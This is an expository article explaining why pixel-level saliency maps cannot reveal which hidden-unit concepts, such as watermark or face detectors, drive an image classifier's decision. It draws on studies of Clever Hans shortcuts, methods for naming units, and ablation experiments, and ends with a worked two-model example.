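# Why pixel-level saliency maps miss the concepts that hidden units encode

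## Saliency maps, hidden units and unintended concepts

A saliency map scores how much each pixel in an image mattered to a classifier's output for one class. Researchers usually display it as a colour overlay on the image. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "safe", and the map highlights the safe's door, which has a faint text watermark across it. A network that detects doors, dials and hinges could produce the same label and much the same map as one that detects lettering and learned to answer "safe" because many training photographs of safes had watermarks. Saliency maps are generally ambiguous in this way.

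A saliency map that fits two incompatible accounts of a decision cannot justify that decision, yet people take such maps as reasons. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of the research on this problem concerns convolutional networks. A colour image enters such a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns a stack of grids into a new stack using filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network places a filter over one spot, multiplies each value under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones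 with zero. The network repeats these steps across the grid with the same weights. The resulting grid of values is the filter's activation map, and the filter's slot in the new stack is called a channel. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a high value in an activation map marks a place where the channel's pattern occurs.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained several small networks of this kind, one of which is short enough to describe in full. Its input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. The image passes through two layers of 96 channels, then a pooling step, which shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two layers of 192 channels and another pooling step follow, then two more layers of 192. The last layer has ten channels, one for each class in the dataset, and each produces a map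 of 6 by 6 values. The network averages each map's 36 values to get the score for that class.

A class score, or logit, is the number the network outputs for one class before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

In other networks the last convolutional layer holds general-purpose channels instead of one per class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write out the class score for a common design of this type:

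$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \text{mean}(A^k)$$

$A^k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links this channel to class $c$. If channel 40 responds to lettering and has a large positive weight for "safe", lettering anywhere in the picture raises the score for "safe". Other designs put fully connected layers before the output, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below.

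A hidden unit is one neuron or one convolutional channel between the input and the output. Training adjusts the weights until the network outputs the right labels, but a label such as "safe" doesn't specify which patterns the hidden units should detect. Units near the input respond to only a few pixels each, while deeper ones cover larger parts of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, so researchers often start there when looking for units that respond to nameable things.

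### The gradient map and its relatives

The plainest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a classifier simple enough to read directly, one that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

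$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, or the rate at which the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes $w$ in a single backward pass. Each pixel has three entries in $w$, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. A bright spot on the map therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map does not distinguish changes that would raise the score from changes that would lower it.

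They use the class score instead of the probability, since the probability of "safe" can go up merely because the score for another class went down. They give this reason when they synthesise images typical of a class, but it also applies to saliency maps.

A gradient saliency map can leave a pixel dark even when the pixel matters a great deal to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the problem with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the increase in $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

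Several later methods try to repair this or produce cleaner pictures. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that this gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one, then multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from its baseline value. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, sends the gradient backwards but drops negative signals at every ReLU. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, adds them into one coarse map, and enlarges it to the size of the image. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP),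 from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

These methods are not fully independent of one another. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input when the activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, and the calculation includes the bias terms. Agreement between two such maps is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

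Some of the methods come with guarantees. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input must have identical attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates these axioms and cautions that the proofs singling out Integrated Gradients assume a particular class of methods and a particular path.

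Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for a method that assigns credit to pixels, but it limits what the method can show about hidden units. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but one encodes lettering in a single channel and the other spreads the same information over thirty. The axiom requires identical maps for both. A method that satisfies it can therefore describe how outputs depend on pixels, but not how the network encodes anything in between. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP violates the axiom, so its scores can depend on the network's internals. But when LRP runs all the way back to the image, it still gives the user only one number per pixel.

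### Concepts, unintended units and Clever Hans behaviour

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as lettering, fur or a face, and that a hidden unit responds to. Sometimes no single unit responds to the concept, but a combination of many units in a layer does. Researchers call this a concept direction. An unintended unit is a hidden unit that responds to a concept the network was not trained to recognize, such as a lettering channel in a network trained to label objects. Unintended units are not necessarily harmful. A face channel might legitimately help the network recognize a class such as "wig", since wigs tend to appear above faces.

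The harmful case is called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. In machine learning, the term means that a model reaches a right answer through an accidental cue. Test accuracy will not reveal this as long as the test images contain the same cue.

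*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that relied on a printed source tag to recognise horses. The study used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, to compare a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of local image features. Both recognised horses well. On one horse photograph, the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the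 Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The saliency map led to that discovery because the tag sat in a corner, well away from any horse, so location alone was enough to identify the cue. Location doesn't help when lettering runs across the door of a safe, because the text and the safe overlap in the image.

People reading saliency maps can miss a cue even when it occupies its own region of the image. The neural network in the same study had also learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly uniform blue. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the problem when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after grouping the maps by similarity with a clustering algorithm. Changing the style of padding strongly changed the network's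 output.

### Where, what and dependence

A saliency map addresses the question of where in the image the evidence for a decision lies, but not what the network recognised there or whether the decision depends on that.

Saliency maps have had real success at locating objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with boxes derived from gradient maps. Their network was trained only on image labels, not object locations, and its error was 46.4 per cent with five guesses allowed per image. The winner, which was trained on locations, had an error of 29.9 per cent, and their own fully supervised system from the previous year had 50.0 per cent. The boxes also relied on colour segmentation, because the raw map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Selvaraju and colleagues later compared methods on the same network, VGG-16, and measured errors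 of 51.5 per cent for gradient maps and 46.4 per cent for Grad-CAM.

A good localisation score does not prove that a map is faithful to the network, though. A classifier may properly use the background, and a map that accurately shows this will score lower. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. A bright patch in an odd place may therefore mean that the classifier uses that region or that the map is wrong.

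A saliency map shows where in an image the network found evidence, but not what it recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network placed three people in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three maps highlighted the region of the eyes. When the researchers examined the hidden units behind each prediction, they interpreted them as responding to large irises and round eyes in the child, to visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye in the young adult, and to heavy wrinkles in the oldest face. Those names are human interpretations of example images, and another observer might choose different ones, but the maps plainly left out something that differed from face to face. Lapuschkin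 and colleagues mention that one can compute such pixel scores without understanding any individual neuron. This makes saliency maps easy to apply to a new network, but it also means that they don't identify the concepts its hidden units encode.

Testing whether a decision depends on something means asking what would happen without it. A gradient only measures how the score reacts to tiny changes in single pixels. Removing all the lettering to see whether the output stays "safe" is a much larger change, and the flat curve above shows that a gradient can fail to predict the effect of such a change. The direct test is to edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, or to ablate a unit in the network, which means setting its output to zero and watching the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that editing an image may lower the score only because the network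 never saw anything like the altered picture in training.

Knowing what a unit responds to also does not show whether the prediction depends on it. Achtibat and colleagues report that the images that activate a unit most strongly are not always those for which the network uses it. In the photograph of the safe, a lettering channel could be highly active but have a weight near zero for "safe", so the watermark would contribute almost nothing. Or the weight could be large, but the dial could provide enough evidence for the label without the lettering. Painting out the lettering would then lower the class score without changing the label.

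## Units that respond to text, watermarks and faces

A trained network's hidden units have no labels, so someone who suspects that a classifier recognises safes by their watermarks first has to find the unit that responds to lettering among many others. ResNet18, a small and widely used image classifier, has 512 units in the last layer before its class scores, and ResNet152, a deeper version, has 2,048.

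### How a unit gets its name

The simplest way to name a unit is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Images chosen to illustrate a unit are called its reference images. If the top fifteen all contain printed letters, "lettering" is a reasonable name. (Achtibat and colleagues choose them instead by how much the unit contributed to a prediction.)

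The images that activate a unit most can mislead, even when the unit's purpose is known. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) examined ResNet18's output for "Siberian husky" on the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The image with the highest activation belonged to the class "dogsled". Pictures with several dogs scored extremely high, as did some with snowy backgrounds.

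A different failure occurs when the image set doesn't contain the concept. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, that appears to respond to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate the unit suggest some other concept.

Synthesised images don't depend on a dataset. The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this hundreds of times. Without constraints, the image tends to fill with noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Feature Visualization, a method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, reduces this noise by building the image from frequencies instead of separate pixels and by randomly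 shifting, rotating or rescaling it before each step. The pictures are still strange, and Bykov and colleagues concede that photographs are generally easier to understand.

Both approaches leave the naming to a person. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates it for convolutional channels. It needs a set of images with outlines around the things in them, each outline carrying a label such as "door" or "grass". For each channel, the method marks the regions where the activation map exceeds a threshold, and compares them with the outlined regions for every label:

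$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels where the channel is active and $L$ is the set of pixels that carry the label. The ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Network Dissection gives the channel the label with the highest ratio. It can only use labels from its list, so it can't label any channel a watermark detector unless someone has outlined watermarks.

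Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, tried to remove that restriction with MILAN, a system that writes a short caption for each unit. They credit Zeiler and Fergus (2014) and Bau and colleagues (2017) with showing that some units in later layers respond to particular objects and parts of objects, and cite later work by Bau and colleagues on units that can trigger specific class predictions.

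MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask over each to show where the activation was strongest. It then looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of masked images. The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe those regions with $d$. The second measures how likely people are to use $d$ for any unit at all, so subtracting it penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2, because a full penalty discourages common words like "the" and produces broken English. In practice MILAN generates 50 likely captions and re-ranks them with this formula.

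Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues paid annotators to look at the masked images for about 20,000 units from seven networks and summarise what the highlighted regions showed. Three people described each unit. Their captions can express things that no fixed list is likely to contain. For example, one unit in a scene classifier responded to grass near animals but not to grass without them.

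### How reliable the names are

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on units from networks not used in its training, comparing its captions with human descriptions using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Agreement among the human annotators was also low, averaging between 0.17 and 0.27 on the same scale depending on the network, so some units evidently have no obvious name.

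MILAN makes several kinds of errors. It labeled one unit "noodle dishes" where a person saw yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It labeled a unit for sea life "similar color patterns". A unit that responded to the crowd at sports events was labeled "athletes", which describes the rest of the picture instead of the highlighted part. Another unit responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, but its caption left out the cupcakes.

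In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic weakness in comparing captions with human descriptions. The annotators see only the images that activate a unit most, so a caption that matches their description captures those images but may reveal little about how the unit behaves on others.

Kopf and colleagues test a unit's name by generating pictures of what it describes. If a method names a unit "submarine", they use an image generator to make 50 pictures of submarines, then run these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network. If the name is right, the submarines should activate the unit more than the controls do. They measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control picture. A score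 of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

AUROC measures selectivity, or how well a unit's activation separates images with a concept from images without it. A selective unit may have no influence on the network's decision.

Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on output units, whose correct names are the class labels. Correct names averaged an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on four networks, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested three naming methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. Besides MILAN, they tested CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's most activating images with words, and INVERT, which picks the label whose images the unit's activation best separates from other images.

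| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

*Average AUROC of unit names in the test by Kopf and colleagues. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes.*

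MILAN's names were on average not much better than random ones. The test may be part of the reason, since MILAN often produces captions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. INVERT also has an advantage because it chooses names that maximise the same quantity the test measures. But CLIP-Dissect doesn't have this advantage and still did far better than MILAN. Every method generally gave worse names to units in earlier layers, perhaps because the patterns there are hard to put into words.

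MILAN's scores varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on most of the networks, so some of its captions must be good. This variation affects the findings on faces and text below, because both started from searches for particular words in MILAN's captions. Such a search can find real face or text units, but it will miss any that MILAN described as "similar patterns" and may include some that MILAN described wrongly.

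### Faces

ImageNet has no class for human faces, but many of its photographs contain them. Because of privacy concerns, Yang and colleagues released a version in 2021 with the faces blurred, along with networks trained on it. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether blurring had kept these networks from developing units that respond to faces.

Researchers captioned a selection of units in 12 networks trained on images with blurred faces, and the same units in ordinary versions of these networks. The reference images were all unblurred. They then searched the captions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every matching unit. They counted 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces, so blurring reduced the number by a third. Several of the remaining units appeared to respond preferentially, though not exclusively,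 to women's faces or to Asian faces.

A network trained on blurred human faces can still respond to sharp ones, possibly because animal faces, which share some of the same features, were still visible in the training images. The blurring might also have missed some people.

The manual inspection makes it unlikely that many of the 213 units were false alarms, but the count is evidence only that the units respond selectively to faces. Hernandez and colleagues did not ablate the face units or edit faces out of pictures in this experiment, so it doesn't show that any classification depended on those units. Selectivity is arguably what matters for a privacy audit, because someone who reuses the network for another task can train a new output layer directly on the face units' activations.

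### Watermarks

Searching captions for a word only works if the investigator already has a concept in mind. Bykov and colleagues designed DORA for the case where nobody knows what to look for. They assume that a unit for something foreign to the task, such as a watermark, will behave unlike most other units in its layer. The method needs the network but no images, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a layer, usually a late one, and synthesise a few images for each of its units by the gradient procedure described above. For ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues made five images per unit with 500 steps each.
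2. Run the images made for unit $i$ through the network and record how strongly every unit in the layer responds on average. This gives unit $i$ a list of numbers, $r_i$, with one entry for each unit.
3. Compare the lists. The distance between units $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{(1 - \cos(r_i, r_j))/2}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Two units whose preferred images produce the same pattern of responses across the layer have a distance of zero.
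4. Flag the units that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Bykov and colleagues used a standard algorithm called the local outlier factor, set at first to flag about 1 per cent of the units.
5. Look at the flagged units' synthesised images, and test any suspicion on real photographs.

The DORA paper tests whether its distances can reveal foreign concepts. It uses a network trained on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, and checks whether the digit outputs stand out. With the local outlier factor as the detector, the version of the distance described here separated digits from photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for a distance based on ordinary correlation between activations. But across all five outlier detectors in the experiment, DORA's distance averaged 0.76 and plain correlation averaged 0.80, so DORA's advantage depends on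 the detector. Digits on a black background also look very different from photographs, so a real watermark unit may be harder to find.

One of the flagged units in ResNet18, unit 154, had synthesised images with shapes that resembled Chinese characters. Many photographs in ImageNet carry Chinese watermarks, and earlier studies had connected these with the class "carton". Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary photographs and measured how well each unit separated the copies from the originals. Unit 154 had an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The units closest to it by DORA's distance were also sensitive to the characters, so the network had several watermark units.

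Bykov and colleagues also gave the synthesised images for this group of units to the network, which most often predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". This hints that the units feed into those classes, but a synthesised image may contain patterns other than the characters, and it looks nothing like the photographs the network normally processes. The evidence for unit 154 itself shows only that it responds selectively.

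Unit 427 in DenseNet121, another network trained on ImageNet, is a similar case. DORA did not flag it at the 1 per cent threshold, but did when Bykov and colleagues raised the threshold to 3.5 per cent, which gave them 35 units. The unit's synthesised images resembled Latin letters, and it separated photographs with Latin text from those without with an AUROC of 0.84.

Medical classifiers often start from networks trained on ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues therefore continued training DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, updating all of the network's weights. Afterwards, unit 427 still had an AUROC of 0.81 for Latin text, and a unit in the same layer still detected Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted after fine-tuning. Their measurements don't quite support this, because they show only that the network could still detect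 text. Testing whether text affected its diagnoses would require ablating the unit or adding text to X-rays and watching the output. The result is still concerning, because X-rays often have markers printed on them and the classifier could use a unit that detects them.

An outlier unit isn't necessarily faulty. When Bykov and colleagues applied DORA to CLIP, the strongest outlier was a unit for white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. DORA may also miss units that respond to watermarks if they make up a large share of a layer, because they are then no longer unusual.

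#### Which classes react

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 popular networks trained on ImageNet to find out how common the problem was. The networks included older convolutional designs such as AlexNet and VGG, as well as vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The researchers made four altered copies of each of 998 ImageNet photographs, placing seven random characters somewhere in the image. The characters were Chinese, Latin, Hindi or digits. They then measured how well each class score separated the altered photographs from the originals.

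The classes that reacted most to Latin letters, Hindi or digits tended to be ones where text is a sensible clue, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but those that reacted most to Chinese characters had no natural connection with writing. They included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The scores of some other classes reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores rose or fell in response to the characters.

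The watermark on the safe is a real example. In the DORA study, Bykov and colleagues had already noticed that ResNet18's outputs for "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to some of the same photographs, even though brooms and safes look nothing alike. Those photographs all had a watermark.

The survey used AUROC, as the test of unit 154 did, but it supports a stronger conclusion because it tested class scores, which are part of the network's output. A high AUROC for a hidden unit shows only that the unit responds to the characters. If adding characters to a photograph, an edit like pasting a source tag onto a Ferrari, reliably changes the score for "safe", then the network's output depends on them. A high AUROC doesn't show how often the change alters the predicted label.

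*Mark My Words* cites Li and colleagues' *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), which reports that performance fell by an average of 10.6 per cent when transparent Chinese watermarks were added to ImageNet's validation images. Bykov and colleagues suggest that class scores sensitive to the watermarks could be the cause. This is plausible, but a watermark also covers part of the picture, and that alone might reduce accuracy. A comparison with equally large marks in another script would help to separate the two effects.

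The survey ends with a simple repair for people who reuse these networks. Bykov and colleagues kept the hidden layers of DenseNet161 fixed and trained a new output layer to recognise the 256 classes of another collection, Caltech-256. They repeated this while leaving out more and more of the units most sensitive to Chinese characters. Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the units made the new class scores much less sensitive to the characters, and leaving out up to 10 per cent did not significantly affect accuracy. This is close to an ablation, although the output layer was retrained each time and so could adjust to the missing units. The results are good evidence that the sensitive units carried the watermark signal into the new classifier, and they suggest that the classifier didn't need those units to stay accurate.

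### Text labels planted in the training images

When watermarks occur naturally in training images, nobody can be sure how much a network learned from them or what other features appeared with them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a planted cue, an artefact that experimenters add to training images so that they know what the model can rely on.

The experiment used 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each. Half of the images in every class had the correct class name written in the top left corner. A ResNet18 was trained from scratch on this set, with a tenth of the images held out for validation. The test set had 100 different photographs per class, each with a randomly chosen and usually wrong class name written on it. A network unaffected by the writing would do as well on these as on photographs without it. The ResNet18 classified 58.8 per cent correctly, compared with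 69.9 per cent of images without the misleading text.

MILAN captioned 1,024 of the network's units, and 300 of the captions contained "text", "word" or "letter". Almost a third of these units apparently responded to the writing, or at least to patterns that MILAN described that way. Hernandez and colleagues then removed text units to see whether the predictions improved.

They first ablated each text unit on its own and recorded how much accuracy fell on the validation images, which had no misleading labels. Then they ablated the units cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy the least. After 13 units, accuracy on the mislabelled test images rose by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7 per cent. As a control, they ordered all units the same way, regardless of caption, and ablating them improved accuracy by less than one point. So the captions did identify units that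 mattered, despite MILAN's poor average in the test by Kopf and colleagues.

Removing the text units made the network give the right answer more often, so some of its wrong answers had come from those units. Unlike the face counts, this result is evidence that the network's answers depended on the units.

Hernandez and colleagues chose to remove 13 units by tracking accuracy on the mislabelled test images. In ordinary use, nobody would have such a test set unless they already knew about the problem. When they used only the validation images to decide when to stop, they removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 1,000. Even removing 13 units recovered less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. The rest of the dependence may have run through the text units that they left in place, or through units that respond to text among other things but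 have captions that don't mention it.

Hernandez and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate a finding about CLIP, a model trained on text and images together. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if someone wrote "iPod" on it. The apple is still fully visible, so the changed answer shows that the model depends on the writing, but it does not by itself identify the units responsible.

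Unlike an ImageNet classifier, CLIP is trained to match pictures with text, and reading the words in a photograph of a shop front or a book cover is a good way to do that. Its text units are therefore less clearly unintended than the watermark units in ResNet18. CLIP also responds to particular words, whereas Bykov and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks with strings of random characters to rule out a response to specific words or phrases.

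### How a cue spreads over many units

The text experiment suggests that a cue is not confined to a handful of units that do nothing else, so removing units may not solve the problem. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) examines this question directly with a measure called the neuron spurious score.

Le and colleagues' main example is ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. To test this, Le and colleagues inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. ResNet18 classified 57 per cent of the malignant lesions correctly without a patch and 37 per cent with one. Because the patch was added by editing the images,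 the drop shows that the classifier depends on it.

To find the units responsible, they produced a Grad-CAM map for each unit in the last hidden layer, using the unit's activation in place of a class score. They kept only the strongest region of each map and calculated what fraction of it fell on the patch:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|B_{ij} \cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}$$

$B_{ij}$ is the strongest region for unit $i$ in image $j$, and $M_j$ is the area of the patch. The score, averaged over 50 training images, ranges from 0 for a unit that never focuses on the patch to 1 for one that always does.

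The scores in ResNet18 ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units above 0.7 focused consistently on the patch, and units below 0.2 mostly on the lesion. Many units scored in between and focused on the patch in some images and the lesion in others. When Le and colleagues ablated the units above 0.7, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37 to 40 per cent. So these units accounted for some of the network's dependence on the patch, but most of it came from other parts of the network.

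Other repairs worked much better. One was to retrain only the output layer, on data in which the patch no longer predicted the diagnosis, and leave the hidden layers unchanged. This raised accuracy on the same group to 71 per cent. Retraining set 80 per cent of the output layer's weights to zero, yet the units it still used had almost the same average spurious score as before, 0.39 instead of 0.40. The improvement evidently came from combining the units differently rather than discarding those that focused on the patch. PruSC, a method that removes connections throughout the network, reached 73 per cent and lowered the average score to 0.18, but it had to prune almost half of the network.

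Le and colleagues also tried to remove everything in ResNet18 that encoded the patch, using only images without patches to search for a smaller network inside the trained one. This smaller network classified malignant lesions almost the same way with and without a patch. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch had fallen from 57 to 49 per cent, so the connections that carried information about the patch must also have carried information about the disease.

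In vision transformers, the cue was even harder to trace to individual units. The average score in ViT-B/16 was 0.23 for the skin lesions, and Le and colleagues found no clear group of units devoted to the patch. Yet the network relied on the patch even more than ResNet18 did, correctly classifying only 16 per cent of malignant lesions that had one. A network can therefore rely on a cue even when every unit has a low spurious score.

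Le and colleagues calculate the spurious score using a saliency map for each unit, and they identify the cue by its location alone. This can work for a coloured patch beside a lesion, but not for a cue that overlaps the object, like the watermark on the safe.

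## How a saliency map adds the units together and loses which one mattered

When lettering runs across the door of a safe, a unit for doors and a unit for letters respond to nearly the same pixels. A saliency map has only one score per pixel, so it combines the two units' contributions. For the gradient map, the chain rule gives the exact formula for this combination.

### The sum over units

Choose a hidden layer that every path from the pixels to the output passes through, and call the values of its units $z_1, \dots, z_K$. (In a convolutional layer, each position in each activation map counts as one value.) A pixel $x$ can affect the class score $S$ only by changing these values, so

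$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

In each product, $\partial S/\partial z_k$ is how strongly the class score responds to unit $k$, and $\partial z_k/\partial x$ is how strongly unit $k$ responds to the pixel. ResNet18's last hidden layer has 512 units, so each pixel has 512 of these products. Displayed separately, they would make one map per unit, but the gradient saliency map shows only their sum at each pixel. Many different sets of 512 numbers have the same sum, so nobody can recover each unit's contribution from the map.

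The condition about paths matters because some networks, including ResNets, have shortcut connections that carry values past certain layers. If a layer has a shortcut around it, the sum above would leave out whatever the shortcut carries.

Several other methods inherit the sum. Gradient times input multiplies the total by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the totals along its path, and an average of sums is still a sum over the same units. LRP uses a different rule, which Lapuschkin and colleagues write as

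$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of the class score that unit $j$ has received, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$, one layer below, to the activation of unit $j$. Each unit passes its share down in proportion to these contributions, and each unit below adds up what it receives. LRP therefore computes a score for every hidden unit on its way to the pixels. These scores make it possible to split the sum back into units, but the finished map no longer contains them.

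Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer and gives every channel its own weight, so it might seem to escape the problem. Selvaraju and colleagues define it in two steps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in the activation map $A^k$, and $\alpha_k$ is how much a small change at one position affects the class score, on average. The second step multiplies each activation map by its weight $\alpha_k$ and adds the results, which again leaves one number per position. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU to show only evidence in favour of the class. They report that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object and located it less accurately.

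### Two models with the same map

A constructed example small enough to work out by hand shows what the addition costs. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a "metal door" unit and a "lettering" unit, and its activation maps have only four positions. The photograph shows a safe with a watermark across its door, so both units respond in the top row:

$$A^{\text{door}} = A^{\text{lettering}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

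The class score for "safe" is a weighted sum of the two maps' averages, which are both 1. Model P gives the door unit a weight of 1 and the lettering unit a weight of 0, and Model Q does the reverse, so both models have a class score of 1.

For Grad-CAM, changing one position by a small amount changes the map's average by a quarter of that amount, so $\alpha_k$ is a quarter of the unit's weight. (Selvaraju and colleagues state that $\alpha_k$ equals the weight in networks of this kind. Their formula gives the weight divided by the number of positions, but a constant factor doesn't change the picture.) Both models therefore have the same map:

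$$L_P = L_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose someone removes the lettering from the photograph without changing the door. The lettering unit falls to zero. Model P still scores 1, and model Q scores 0.

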